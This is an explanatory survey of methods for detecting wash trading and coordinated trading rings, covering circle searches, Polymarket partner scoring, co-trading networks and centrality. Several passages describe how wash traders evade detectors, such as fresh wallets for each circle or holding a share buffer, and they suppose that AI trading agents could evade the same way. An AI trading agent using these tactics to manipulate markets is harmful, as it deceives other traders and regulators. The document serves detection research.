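### Schemes that leave no circle

The simplest searches miss the most wash trading. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 600 markets on Polymarket, where people bet on future events, and found that wash trades made up about 1% of trading in the median market. It looked only for accounts that traded with themselves or immediately reversed a trade, so it would have missed any scheme that used a longer circle.

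Even a thorough search fails if the accounts trade with outsiders partway round the circle. Suppose X sells 1,000 tokens to Y, and Y sells them to a stranger. X then buys 1,000 from a second stranger. If one person owns X and Y, their total position is unchanged, but no arrow leads from the first stranger to the second, so the circle never closes. Merging X and Y, as with Dana's two accounts, would reveal the circle, but on a blockchain an investigator would first have to find a funding link between them. The owner risks losing money, because the price may move between the trades with strangers.

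A wash trader can also stay below Victor and Weintraud's threshold of 100 by using each group of accounts only once. With 300 wallets, they could run 100 separate circles of three, each with a count of one. Lowering the threshold would flag more honest traders who happened to buy back a token from the person they had sold it to. La Morgia and colleagues didn't require repetition, so they could still catch these circles if the wallets shared a funder or an exit. But they point out that someone who always moves an NFT on to a new account leaves no circle. This is expensive, but it looks almost the same as ordinary trading.

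None of these studies tested AI trading agents, but the searches depend on the pattern of trades, not on who or what places the orders. If one owner's forty agents kept passing a token around the same forty wallets, they should be as easy to catch as a person doing it by hand. But agents could make evasion easier by opening new wallets for every circle and keeping track of which ones they had used.

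Agents that merely share a model are less likely to set off a circle detector, because they tend to be on the same side of the market at the same time and so have little reason to trade with each other. A false alarm seems more likely in a token with very few traders. If two unrelated agents both made a market there, they could sell the same tokens back and forth more than a hundred times and end the day with the holdings they started with.

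## Scoring accounts by whom they trade with

A search for circular trades fails when an account outside the group takes one of the orders. Another method scores each account on how readily it closes its positions, and then on whether the accounts it trades with do the same. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, applied this method to every trade on the prediction market Polymarket and estimated that about a quarter of the volume was wash trading.

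### How trading on Polymarket works

Each Polymarket market is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a team will win a championship. People buy Yes or No shares, and once the answer is known, each correct share pays a dollar and each wrong share pays nothing. If one person offers 60 cents for a Yes share and another offers 40 cents for a No share, the exchange takes the dollar and issues one of each. Owners can wait for the result or sell their shares earlier. The exchange matches orders in an order book and records each trade, with both wallet addresses, on Polygon, a public blockchain.

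During the study period, Polymarket didn't check users' identities, and trading was free. Users also had a reason to look active, because crypto companies often give free tokens to their most active users (an airdrop) and traders hoped Polymarket would do the same. In *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025), Allen Sirolly said that peaks in authentic trading followed news about the events people were betting on, while peaks in wash trading were more likely to follow rumours about a token.

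Cheap shares were the easiest way to build up volume. Polymarket counted every traded share as a dollar of volume, whatever its price, according to *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning* (Schwartz, 2024). A trader could buy a million shares at a tenth of a cent each for $1,000, and every resale between the trader's own wallets would add another $1 million to the reported volume.

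The schemes varied. In a market on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by 1.0% to 1.5% in 2024, two wallets named MAY175 and MAY176 sold the same 7,291 No shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. Then an outsider's order came between theirs and left both wallets holding shares. In another market, 16 wallets passed 95 shares along a chain of 985 trades. The first wallet bought the shares from outsiders, and the last sold them back to outsiders.

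### The starting score

A wallet's starting score is the fraction of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. Closing a position means reducing it by at least 99.5% from its peak. Suppose a wallet trades 800 shares in a market where it buys and then sells out, and 200 shares in a market where it buys and waits for the result. Its starting score is 0.8, because collecting a payout doesn't count as closing.

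The 0.5% allowance covers wallets that leave a few shares unsold. One wallet, Mazric, bought 30,128 shares in a trade with a partner and later sold 30,125 of them. Weighting the score by volume deals with another disguise, in which a wallet mixes its wash trades with small, genuine bets in many other markets.

A high starting score is weak evidence on its own because market makers close positions all day, and so do arbitrage traders, who profit from price gaps between related contracts. Positions that traders opened and later closed accounted for two-thirds of all volume on Polymarket.

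### Averaging over trading partners

The program then adjusts the scores in rounds. A wallet's new score is half its starting score plus half the average current score of its trading partners, weighted by how many shares it traded with each:

x ← ½(x⁰ + Bx)

Here x is the list of current scores and x⁰ is the list of starting scores. B is a table with one row per wallet. Each row gives the fraction of that wallet's volume, across all markets, that it traded with each other wallet, and the entries in a row add up to 1.

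Suppose one person owns wallets A and B. Each wallet trades 100 shares, 95 with the other wallet and 5 with a market maker, M. M trades another 490 shares with a group of ordinary bettors, H, who trade only with M and hold their shares until the result. A, B and M always close their positions, so their scores start at 1, while H's starts at 0. M's total volume is 500 shares, 2% of it with A and B together and 98% with H.

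| Round | A and B | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.755 | 0.255 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.635 | 0.378 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.695 | 0.317 |
| Final | 0.985 | 0.675 | 0.338 |

In the first round, A and B stay at 1 because all their partners have a score of 1. M drops to ½ × (1 + 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0) = 0.51, because almost all of its trading is with holders. H rises to 0.5 because its only partner had a score of 1. M's score then goes up and down as H's changes, but the swings get smaller each time. The three wallets that close their positions all began with a score of 1, but the maker ends up well below the pair.

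The scores settle like this on any set of trades. A wallet's error is the gap between its current score and its final score. The starting scores never change, so they add nothing to the error, and a wallet's error in the next round is half the average error of its partners. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the largest error at least halves every round. After ten rounds, it is less than a thousandth of its original size. On the Polymarket data, the program stopped after 12 rounds.

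The final score is also a weighted sum. Half of it comes from the wallet's own starting score, a quarter from its partners' starting scores, an eighth from those of its partners' partners, and so on. In a closed cluster, most of these partners are other members, so if all the members close their positions, they all keep scores near 1.

The rounds don't change the average score when wallets are weighted by volume. In the example, this average is 0.588 in every row of the table. On Polymarket, it was 0.747.

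### Choosing a cut-off for each market

The program flags a trade only if both wallets score at or above a cut-off. With a single cut-off for the whole exchange, the result depends heavily on the number chosen: 0.9 flags 29.2% of all share volume, and 0.99 flags 18.0%. Sirolly and colleagues preferred to set a separate cut-off for each market, at the point where the suspected wash traders have the least to do with everyone else. A wallet is a suspect if it has at least one flagged trade in that market. The measure of how much suspects trade with others is called spillover:

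spillover = 1 − (volume between two suspects ÷ volume involving at least one suspect)

The program tests cut-offs between 0.8 and 0.99, rejects any with a spillover above 10%, and picks the one with the lowest spillover. It treats all spillovers below 0.1% as equal and breaks ties by choosing the lowest cut-off, which flags the most volume. If no cut-off qualifies, it flags nothing in that market.

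Suppose all the trades in the example took place in one market. With a cut-off of 0.98, A and B are the only suspects. They traded 95 shares with each other and 10 with M, so the spillover is 1 − 95/105, or about 9.5%. This is below the 10% limit, so the program flags the 95 shares. If they had traded 94 shares with each other and 6 each with M, the spillover would have been 11.3%, and the program would have flagged nothing. A small change in behaviour can therefore prevent the program from flagging a scheme close to the limit.

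In the Pennsylvania market, about a third of the 453 wallets started with a score of at least 0.9. After three rounds, 13.7% still did, and only five of those had traded with another wallet that scored as high. Three of the five were MAY wallets. The program set the cut-off at about 0.915, which gave a spillover of 2.2% and flagged 56.8% of the market's volume. A cut-off of 0.998 would have kept MAY175 as a suspect but not MAY176, and nearly all of the suspects' trading would then have counted as spillover.

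The cut-off is set separately for each market, but the scores use a wallet's trades across all markets, which should reduce false alarms. Two strangers may happen to open and close positions against each other in one quiet market, but they would probably not do so in every market where they trade.

### What the program flagged

The data ran from November 2022 to 12 October 2025 and covered 67.7 million trades, in which 1.33 million wallets exchanged 29 billion shares for $15.5 billion. The program flagged 24.2% of the share volume. About 30% of wallets had at least one flagged trade, and for 14% of wallets, flagged trades made up more than half of their volume.

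Flagged trading began to climb in July 2024 and peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December. It fell below 5% by May 2025, then returned to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the program flagged 45% of volume in sports markets, 17% in election markets, 12% in other political markets and 3% in crypto markets. Some weeks differed sharply from these averages, including one in March 2025 when it flagged 95% of the volume in election markets.

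Fewer than one market in ten had any flagged trades. This helps to explain why the narrower search in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* found so little wash trading in its median market, although the share in its worst market was 22%. A few markets with huge volumes of wash trading can raise the exchange's total without affecting the median.

The schemes also look bigger in share volume than in dollars. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election had the fifth-highest share volume in Polymarket's history, at 326.5 million, and the program flagged 98.5% of it. All those shares changed hands for $2.6 million. Wash trading was also very cheap. A group of 200 wallets whose names start with "MAY" traded 116.5 million shares and lost $57.86 in total.

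Wash trading on Polymarket probably costs more now, because the platform introduced fees for crypto markets in January 2026, for sports in February and for other categories in March (Qin and Yang, 2026, *Polymarket-v1 Database*). The wash-trading rates from 2024 and 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to current trading. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) used the same method and settings to clean their data on geopolitical markets up to September 2026, and flagged 13.8% of traded shares. This doesn't show whether wash trading has fallen, because they studied different markets, pooled several years of trades and calculated scores from those markets alone.

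### Checking the scores against other evidence

Nobody has a list of proven wash trades on Polymarket, so Sirolly and colleagues compared the scores with information that the program hadn't used, such as how quickly wallets closed their positions. Among wallets that had closed a position, 44% of those scoring at least 0.9 typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of those scoring below 0.8. The price had typically moved by less than a cent for 96% of the high scorers and 35% of the low scorers. This fits wash trading, although a fast market maker may also sell within a minute at almost the same price.

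Funding links gave stronger evidence. The researchers found a network of 1,028 wallets connected by direct transfers of money. Much of it was traceable to a wallet called fengchu, which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others in under four hours. The network traded 792 million shares, worth $407 million, and lost only $511. The program flagged 99.9% of the trading within the network.

The researchers also used transfers, similar names and similar trading records to put together other groups of wallets that appeared to have a common owner. They then measured how much of each group's internal trading the program flagged, and how much Victor and Weintraud's volume matching flagged. The table shows some of these groups, under the researchers' labels.

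| Group | Wallets | Shares traded | Flagged by score | Flagged by volume matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | 109,142 | 932.7 million | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| TenChar | 43,011 | 188.0 million | 90.9% | 0.1% |
| MAY | 200 | 116.5 million | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| Fantasy | 514 | 109.2 million | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 81.9 million | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 21.1 million | 0.0% | 30.0% |
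| 81chain | 1,823 | 2.9 million | 56.0% | 18.8% |

This test is partly circular because the researchers built some of the groups by adding wallets that traded almost exclusively with existing members, and trading that way also produces a high score. The test also covers only groups that look guilty, so it measures how many wash trades the program catches but not how many honest trades it flags.

The program missed most of TwoTrade's wallets because of how their owner arranged them. A few central wallets traded repeatedly, but each outer wallet took part in only one triangle of trades. When a stranger interrupted a triangle, an outer wallet could be left holding shares until the result, which gave it a starting score of zero. That lowered its partners' scores, and many wallets in the group ended up between 0.8 and 0.9, below the cut-offs for their markets.

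The wallet monasa followed a different pattern, selling about 12,000 shares to three partners and buying them back, then repeating this 280 times in a few hours with three new partners each time. It kept at least 3,000 shares throughout, and Sirolly and colleagues cite it as an example of how a wash trader could adapt by holding a buffer to avoid closing a position. It did eventually sell its remaining shares, over nine days.

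The researchers also wrote separate searches for four simple patterns and checked how much of the volume in each one the main program had flagged. It had flagged 95% of the volume in clusters, where wallets trade with several partners, and 85% in chains. The share was lower for pairs that opened and closed positions against each other within three minutes, at 64%, and lowest for triangles, at 12%, mainly because of TwoTrade. Some of the pairs may have been innocent, so the program may have been right not to flag them.

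### How it compares with simpler methods

Across the whole exchange, the volume flagged by both methods made up 80.5% of what volume matching flagged but only 26.5% of what the scoring method flagged. These figures imply that volume matching flagged about 8% of all trading, a third as much as the scoring method.

Sirolly and colleagues changed volume matching in two ways for this comparison. They dropped its requirement that a group trade together unusually often, which helped it because many Polymarket groups completed a circle only once. They also used only its one-hour window, whereas Victor and Weintraud had searched the remaining trades again over a day and a week. Longer windows would probably have found some more circles, but they wouldn't have helped with schemes that began or ended with a stranger, where the scoring method has its main advantage.

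The results for TwoTrade and monasa suggest using both methods. Volume matching caught 72% of the trading within TwoTrade because most of its triangles closed, even though its wallets scored too low to be flagged.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a quicker filter, which excludes purchases by any wallet whose trading is too concentrated among a few partners. It squares the fraction of a wallet's volume traded with each partner, adds the squares, and excludes wallets whose total is 0.5 or above. In the example, A's total is 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.91, so the filter excludes A. But it also excludes a bettor who buys once from M and waits for the result, because a wallet with only one partner has a total of 1, the highest possible value. The filter removed 17.7% of wallets but only 3.9% of the money spent, which suggests that many of those wallets belonged to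 small customers who had traded once or twice. Excluding them does little harm in a study of prices, but the filter would be a poor way to choose suspects. The scoring method avoids this problem because a bettor who buys once and waits starts at zero.

### The presidential market and other disputes

Estimates differ most for the 2024 US presidential election. A week before the vote, Schwartz reported that the crypto research firm Chaos Labs had attributed about a third of the volume in Polymarket's presidential market to wash trading. A second firm, Inca Digital, said wash trading made up a "significant portion" of the volume. Sirolly and colleagues flagged 0% in the main markets on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

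Chaos Labs started with high-volume traders and removed those who seemed to be trading normally, such as market makers. It then looked at each remaining trader's ratio of buying to selling, and at how small their holdings were relative to their volume. Market makers also buy and sell in equal amounts and hold little, so the estimate depends on how well the firm removed them.

The 0% means that no cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99 brought spillover down to 10%, not that the markets were free of wash trading. Because each market has only one cut-off, a real group of wash traders could go unflagged if other high-scoring wallets, such as arbitrage programs, traded heavily with the public. Volume matching doesn't have this weakness, but it misses any scheme that doesn't form a circle. It flagged only 0.1% of volume in the Trump market and 0.2% in the Harris market. The true share of wash trading was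 probably above zero, but neither analysis of the trade graph supports a figure near one-third.

Polymarket told Schwartz that its terms of service prohibit market manipulation. When the Columbia study first appeared in November 2025, the company told Beyoud that it was reviewing the work. The researchers didn't accuse Polymarket of doing the wash trading, and they stressed that their figures were estimates. TokenPost names one critic, the Rutgers statistician Harry Crane, who argues that claims of manipulation are exaggerated or politically driven. As reported there, he objects to such claims in general and doesn't identify an error in the algorithm.

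Two settings, the lowest allowed cut-off and the highest allowed spillover, have a moderate effect on the total. Sirolly and colleagues chose values that did a reasonable job of flagging clusters that looked obviously abnormal in drawings of selected markets. This is a sensible way to start when there are no proven cases, but it means the 24.2% depends partly on what looked suspicious to the researchers.

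The researchers defend the method by noting that even a fixed cut-off of 0.8 flags almost nothing before June 2024. They argue that if the method mistook a lot of honest trading for wash trading, it should have done so in earlier months too. The argument is fairly convincing, but it assumes that honest trading stayed much the same. The researchers say elsewhere that lawful automated trading may also have grown in 2024 and 2025, and programs that close their positions quickly would start with high scores.

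Some trading is hard to classify. In a market on whether the San Jose Sharks would win ice hockey's Stanley Cup, 3,866 wallets bought shares from 12 apparently genuine market makers at 99.6 cents and sold them back at 99.5 cents. The wallets seem to have accepted a tiny loss to create volume. The program generally doesn't flag such trades. The volume is misleading, but the market makers may not have been involved in the plan, so the two sides of each trade could have had different owners.

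### When the traders are AI agents

This method, like a search for circles, would work the same way on AI trading agents. Much of what it caught was probably automated already, since few people would run TenChar's 43,000 wallets by hand. If a token issuer's forty agents traded mostly with each other, they would score close to 1, even if they changed partners every time and never completed a circle.

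The method would be much less useful against agents that coordinate without trading with each other. Two learning traders that both keep a wide spread make their money from outsiders, so their scores would look like M's. Customers' agents that all sell the same stock because they share a model must also sell it to other accounts. Agents that agree on a price by message would be equally hard to find unless they also traded with each other.

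Honest agents could cause false alarms if they came to dominate a market. M's score fell because it traded with people who held their shares, and a market full of short-term traders has few such people. Suppose agents that close every position raised the average starting score, weighted by volume, to 0.95. The average final score would also be 0.95, so accounts scoring at least 0.8 would have to make up at least three-quarters of the volume. If every account in one market scored between 0.8 and 0.99, a cut-off at the lowest of those scores would have no spillover, because every account would be a suspect. The program would then flag every trade in that market, even if each account had a different owner.

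## Grouping accounts that trade at the same times

Circle searches and partner scores only work if the suspicious accounts trade with each other. If ten people learn of a secret takeover and buy the target's shares from strangers, the trade graph contains no circle or closed cluster. An investigator can still connect the ten by when they traded. A co-trading network links two accounts if they trade at the same times more often than would be expected by chance.

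In *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity*, Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues (2011) built such a network for investors in Nokia. They used statistically validated networks, a method that keeps a link only if it passes a statistical test.

### From trades to shared days

The method has five steps:

1. Label each account's day. The program calculates (shares bought − shares sold) ÷ (shares bought + shares sold). Above 0.01 is a buying day, below −0.01 is a selling day, and anything between is a mixed day. Someone who buys 1,000 shares and sells 200 scores 0.67, so that is a buying day.
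2. For each pair of accounts, count the days on which both had a given label. With three labels each, there are nine combinations, such as both buying, or one buying while the other sells.
3. Calculate how likely a count that high would be if the two accounts had chosen their days independently.
4. Keep the link if this probability is below a cut-off that depends on the number of tests.
5. Search the remaining links for communities, which are groups of accounts with many links to each other and few to anyone else.

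The labels don't reflect the size of a trade, so a pensioner who buys 50 shares at a time can match a fund that buys 50,000. Tumminello and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.25 in the first step and found that the choice made little difference.

### Testing one pair

Suppose accounts P and Q each bought a stock on 20 of the year's 250 trading days, and 10 of those days were the same. If Q had picked its days at random, each would have had a 20 in 250 chance of matching one of P's, so the two accounts would have shared about 20 × 20 ÷ 250 = 1.6 days.

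The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible count. Imagine a bag with 250 balls, one for each day, in which P's 20 buying days are red. Drawing 20 balls without putting any back is like choosing Q's days at random. The probability of drawing exactly x red balls is

C(20, x) × C(230, 20 − x) ÷ C(250, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first term counts the ways to pick x of P's days, and the second counts the ways to pick Q's other days from the 230 that remain. The last term counts every possible set of 20 days. Adding up the results for x = 10 to x = 20 gives the probability of sharing at least 10 days, which is about 1 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 9.5 million.

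### Correcting for the number of pairs

An overlap with odds of one in 9.5 million can still occur by chance if an investigator checks enough pairs of accounts. Among 10,000 accounts, there are about 50 million pairs. If every account bought on 20 days chosen at random, about five pairs would share 10 or more days.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance cut-off by the number of tests. With an initial cut-off of 1%, this keeps the chance of even one false link in the whole network to at most 1%.

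| Accounts | Pairs | Cut-off for each pair | Does P and Q's link survive? | Shared days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes | 9 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | No | 12 |

The table is based on one test per pair of accounts. Testing all nine combinations of labels, as Tumminello and colleagues did, would raise the requirement among 10,000 accounts to 13 days.

A cut-off this strict makes it almost impossible to link accounts that trade only a few times. Suppose two accounts each bought on only four days in the year, and on the same four days. The probability of this happening by chance is about one in 159 million, but with 10,000 accounts, the test links a pair only if the probability is below one in 5 billion. Someone who replaced their accounts after every few trades would therefore escape the test.

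A less strict correction controls the false discovery rate, the proportion of kept links that are false. The program ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is smaller than its rank times the Bonferroni cut-off, and keeps every link up to and including that one. Suppose 600 of the 50 million pairs shared at least 10 days. The cut-off at rank 600 would be 600 × 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the program would keep the link between P and Q. About five of the 600 links, or less than 1%, would be due to luck.

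### Who was in the Nokia clusters

The Nokia data came from Finland's central register of shareholdings and covered October 1998 to December 2003. Of 164,130 investors, Tumminello and colleagues kept the 11,385 who had traded the stock on at least 20 days. These investors accounted for 99.8% of the volume.

With the Bonferroni correction, 36,664 links remained among 3,118 investors. More than half of the links joined pairs who tended both to buy on the same days and to sell on the same days. A program called Infomap then divided the investors into 356 clusters with between 2 and 527 members. It models a random walk along the links and groups together the accounts among which the walk tends to stay.

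The register also recorded each investor's type. The largest cluster had more households than chance would predict, and fewer companies and institutions. Three clusters, with 39, 37 and 18 members, had unusually many government bodies and non-profit organisations. Two more had unusually many financial firms. In another six, the members often bought and sold about the same number of shares in a day, so they were probably market makers and day traders.

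These groupings seem to reflect shared habits more than collusion. Public bodies, for example, may follow similar investment policies. The researchers didn't investigate the causes, but they suggested that members of a cluster might use similar strategies, follow the same analysts or exchange information directly.

The method is less suited to wash trading. Two accounts that passed shares back and forth over several days would be on opposite sides each time, and the researchers removed the very few links between accounts trading on opposite sides before they looked for clusters. If the accounts passed the shares back and forth within a single day, each would have both bought and sold that day, and the method could still link them.

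Controlling the false discovery rate instead left 330,404 links among 10,435 investors, and the largest cluster grew to 3,000. The result may be useful for studying how people invest, but it gives an investigator far too many suspects.

### Looking for insider rings in Italy

An insider ring is a small group of people who share confidential information and trade on it. Takeover bids are a good place to look for one because the buyer usually offers more than the market price, so anyone who buys shares before the announcement can expect a profit. Mazzarisi, Ravagnani and colleagues (2024), in *A machine learning approach to support decision in insider trading detection*, looked for rings before five Italian takeover bids. Some of the researchers worked at Consob, Italy's market regulator, which supplied transaction reports covering 2.25 million anonymised investors and 286 stocks from January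 2019 to September 2021.

The most detailed case was the bid for IMA, a machinery maker, announced on 28 July 2020 at €68 a share. The researchers took the 4,844 investors who had traded IMA on at least eight days, built a network with the same three labels, and used Infomap to find clusters. For each member of a cluster, they calculated the same ratio of buying to selling as in the first step, using trades from the month before the announcement, and then averaged it across the cluster. A cluster whose members only bought would score 1.

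With the Bonferroni correction, 1,662 investors were in clusters that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 1,635 belonged to a single cluster made up almost entirely of households, with an average expected profit of €145. The researchers thought the same firm probably managed these investors' portfolios, so the high count may not indicate a large ring.

The other 27 investors were spread over 14 clusters. In one, two companies stood to make an average of €1.58 million each. But seven clusters consisted of households with average expected profits below €900, and in one of these the average was €40. Three clusters had only one member who traded during that month, so their scores don't show whether the members bought together before the bid.

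The choice of correction had a large effect on the number of investors in these strongly buying clusters:

| Takeover target | Bonferroni | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| IMA | 1,662 | 0 |
| UBI | 102 | 28 |
| MolMed | 3 | 1 |
| Panariagroup | 1 | 2 |
| Carraro | 0 | 0 |

For IMA, the less strict correction put 4,417 investors into one cluster. That cluster absorbed the small groups of keen buyers, and its average score was too low to stand out.

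Mazzarisi and colleagues tried a second method to find investors whose own behaviour suddenly changed. It flagged 303 who had bought IMA heavily before the bid but not earlier in the year. Only four were also in the strongly buying clusters. Two of the four were companies that formed a cluster of their own, with expected profits of €277,625 and €241,132. The researchers regard the small overlap as a strength because the methods detect different things. But it could mean that one or both lists are mostly innocent people. Privacy rules kept the outcomes of real investigations out of the data, so the researchers couldn't check.

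A regulator could rank the clusters by how strongly they bought and how much they stood to gain, then investigate those at the top first. If it already suspected someone, it could look up the other investors linked to that person. The date a cluster began to buy might also suggest when the information leaked. Mazzarisi and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, and Consob was not using it in investigations. Any enforcement case would need other evidence.

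### Separating coordination from shared news

The hypergeometric test treats every day as equally likely. Tumminello and colleagues accepted this assumption because the number of investors buying or selling Nokia varied only moderately from day to day. But it can be badly wrong for investors who react to news. Suppose P and Q buy only on days when the company makes an announcement, and there are 40 such days in a year. Each investor's 20 buying days then fall within those 40, so two unrelated investors would share 20 × 20 ÷ 40 = 10 days on average. The test would still treat 10 shared days as a one-in-9.5-million coincidence.

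Accounts also trade at the same times when their owners follow the same advice. Subscribers to one newsletter may all buy on the morning it arrives, and customers of one adviser may sell on the day the adviser changes their portfolios. People can also follow the same strategy without knowing it, for example by investing part of their salary on payday.

One remedy is to compare the network with a shuffled version of the same market. Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte (2025), in *Needles in a haystack*, did this with 2.9 million trades that US company insiders had reported to the SEC between 2014 and 2024. Insiders are executives, directors and large shareholders, who may legally trade their company's shares if they don't use confidential information. The researchers scored each pair of insiders at the same company from 0 to 1 for how closely their trading dates matched. Trades on the same day counted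 fully, and trades more than a week apart didn't count. They linked a pair if its score was above 0.8, both insiders had at least eight trades, and their trades overlapped in at least four weeks.

This produced 7,007 links among 4,650 insiders. When the researchers placed trades at random within the periods when companies normally let insiders trade, they got only 19 links on average. A stricter test kept the date of every real trade but shuffled which of the company's insiders had made it, and this produced about 1,450 links. Busy periods at a company could therefore explain roughly a fifth of the network, which the first test would have missed.

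The shuffle cannot show why accounts trade on similar dates. In the largest group, about 40 insiders at a single company, the dates were so similar that swapping names made no difference. Jaeger and colleagues took this as a sign that the whole group was coordinating, but a fixed company schedule would give the same result. Thirty-six of the group's members seem to have belonged to one family. Relatives may pass on inside information, but they may also lawfully agree to sell their shares together.

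The evidence that the network finds real wrongdoing is thin. Jaeger and colleagues write that the insider with the most unusual set of links, the chief executive of Plug Power, had been prosecuted for insider trading. But the case they cite is a civil class action brought by investors, and they report allegations rather than a verdict. They describe their method as a screening tool that can't establish liability.

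Insiders also commonly trade together. *Insider Purchases Far Below the 52-Week High* (2026) cites earlier research on about 1.5 million insider trades in the US between 1986 and 2016. In more than 40% of them, several insiders at the same company traded in the same direction on the same day or on consecutive days.

Another approach starts with people known to be connected. *Learning hidden cascades via classification* (2025) links Finnish insiders who sat on the same company boards and examines their trades before company announcements. A known relationship makes matching trades more suspicious, but the study assumes that information spread between these people, which an investigator would have to prove.

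### Other ways to measure similar behaviour

Simpler rules can fail to account for matches that happen by chance. *The Signal Credibility Index for Prediction Markets* (2026) recommends grouping wallets that trade in the same direction in more than half of the time intervals over 30 days. Two independent wallets that each bought in 80% of the intervals would both be buying in 64% of them, so this rule could group them by chance. The paper combines the rule with a search for common funders and warns that neither step is complete without identity records.

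*Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) compares what accounts do rather than exactly when they do it. It looks for Sybil accounts, which pose as separate parties but have one controller, by measuring how well a compression program can shrink two wallets' histories together. If both wallets follow the same script, the second history adds little to the size of the compressed file. The method needs no funding link between the wallets, but it has to distinguish Sybil accounts from lawful arbitrage programs, which also repeat themselves.

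Grouping accounts by similar behaviour is safer when nobody is under suspicion. Ito, Hasada and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying dynamical network markers of financial market instability*, sorted the servers that send orders to the Tokyo Stock Exchange into 186 participants, partly by how similarly they traded. They wanted early warning of large price movements, so it didn't matter much if a group didn't exactly match one real trader.

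Daily labels don't work for accounts that trade constantly. If P bought on all 250 days, all of Q's buying days would match, and the test would give a probability of 1. Testing market makers and AI trading agents that are active all day would require much shorter intervals. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) used ten-minute windows to look for shared operators on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found two agents that were both active in 61 of 64 windows. They may have had the same operator, but agents with different operators could also run on the same timer. Agents that share a model may also act alike. Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring how much more alike they act than agents with no contact, in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*.

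## Finding the accounts that others depend on

Once an investigator has a group of suspicious accounts, it helps to know which one the others depend on. That account may supply the money or take the other side of most trades. Centrality measures how much of a network's activity depends on one node, in this case an account. Researchers calculate it in several ways. Different methods can identify different accounts, and most methods rank market makers and exchanges above any manipulator.

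### Four measures of centrality

An account's degree is the number of different accounts it trades with. Degree is quick to calculate, but an account with few partners may still be the only connection between two groups, as Adamic, Brunetti and colleagues point out in *Trading Networks*.

Betweenness picks out these connecting accounts. For every pair of other accounts, the program finds the shortest paths along the links from one to the other. It then adds up the fraction of those paths that go through the account in question, v:

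betweenness of v = sum over all pairs s and t of (shortest paths from s to t through v ÷ all shortest paths from s to t)

Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to partners who are central themselves:

score of v = (1/λ) × sum of the scores of v's partners

Every account starts with a score of 1. In each round, the program replaces each account's score with the sum of its partners' scores, then divides all the sums by the largest one. After enough rounds, the scores stop changing and the divisor settles at a number, λ. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, is a similar measure for graphs with arrows. It divides each account's score among the accounts its arrows point to, so a link from an account with two partners passes on a larger share of that account's score than a link from one with two thousand.

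The fourth measure uses funding links instead of trades. The program counts how many accounts received money from v before they first traded.

Suppose a network has six accounts. A, B and C pass shares among themselves, and D is an ordinary investor. The market maker, M, trades with all four. The funder, F, gave A, B and C their starting money and never trades.

| Account | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality | Accounts funded |
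|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A, B and C (each) | 3 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 3 |

M's betweenness is 3 because the shortest paths from A, B and C to D all go through it. A, B and C trade with each other directly, so those three pairs add nothing to M's score. M ranks first and F ranks last on every measure based on trades, and F ranks first only on the funding count.

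### Why the most central accounts are usually innocent

Adamic and colleagues divided 7.2 million trades in S&P 500 futures, made by 31,585 accounts in August 2009, into 12,032 networks of 600 consecutive trades. Each network covered about 41 seconds on average. For each one, they calculated how unequal the buyers' degrees were and subtracted the same figure for the sellers. A result near 1 means one buyer dominated, and a result near −1 means one seller did. The results ranged from −0.74 to 0.65 and averaged near zero.

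Together with other features of the network's shape, this measure helped predict trading volume, the time between trades and trading costs shortly afterwards. Volume and the time between trades did not, in general, help predict the network's shape. Prediction worked in both directions for price changes and volatility. The researchers suggest that regulators could benefit from monitoring these measures, but they studied market conditions and did not try to identify manipulators.

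Their findings show how easily a lawful trader can become central. The networks resembled a market in which a few intermediaries deal with many other traders. One large order can also make its sender central for a few seconds, because the exchange fills it from many smaller orders. In one network, 52% of traders were in a single strongly connected component, which shows why Victor and Weintraud kept only groups that formed repeatedly.

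Average clustering, which measures how often a trader's partners also trade with each other, was almost the same as random links would produce. In the six-account example, the triangle formed by A, B and C is therefore more unusual than M having four partners.

Brokers and exchanges cause similar false alarms. If the data shows brokers instead of their customers, one broker's node may represent thousands of people. An exchange that pays out crypto to 50,000 customers from one wallet would rank far above F as a common funder.

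### Removing these businesses or allowing for them

The simplest solution is to delete known businesses before ranking the rest. Without M, D has no partners left, while A, B and C have two each. Blockchain researchers can use public lists of exchange wallets, and regulators can ask exchanges which firms are registered as market makers. Replacing a broker's node with one for each customer is better than deleting it, because deletion would also remove the customers' trades.

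Deleting market makers is risky when no list of them exists and the analyst has to guess which accounts they are, because a rule that removes market makers may also remove wash traders. A registered market maker could also take part in a scheme.

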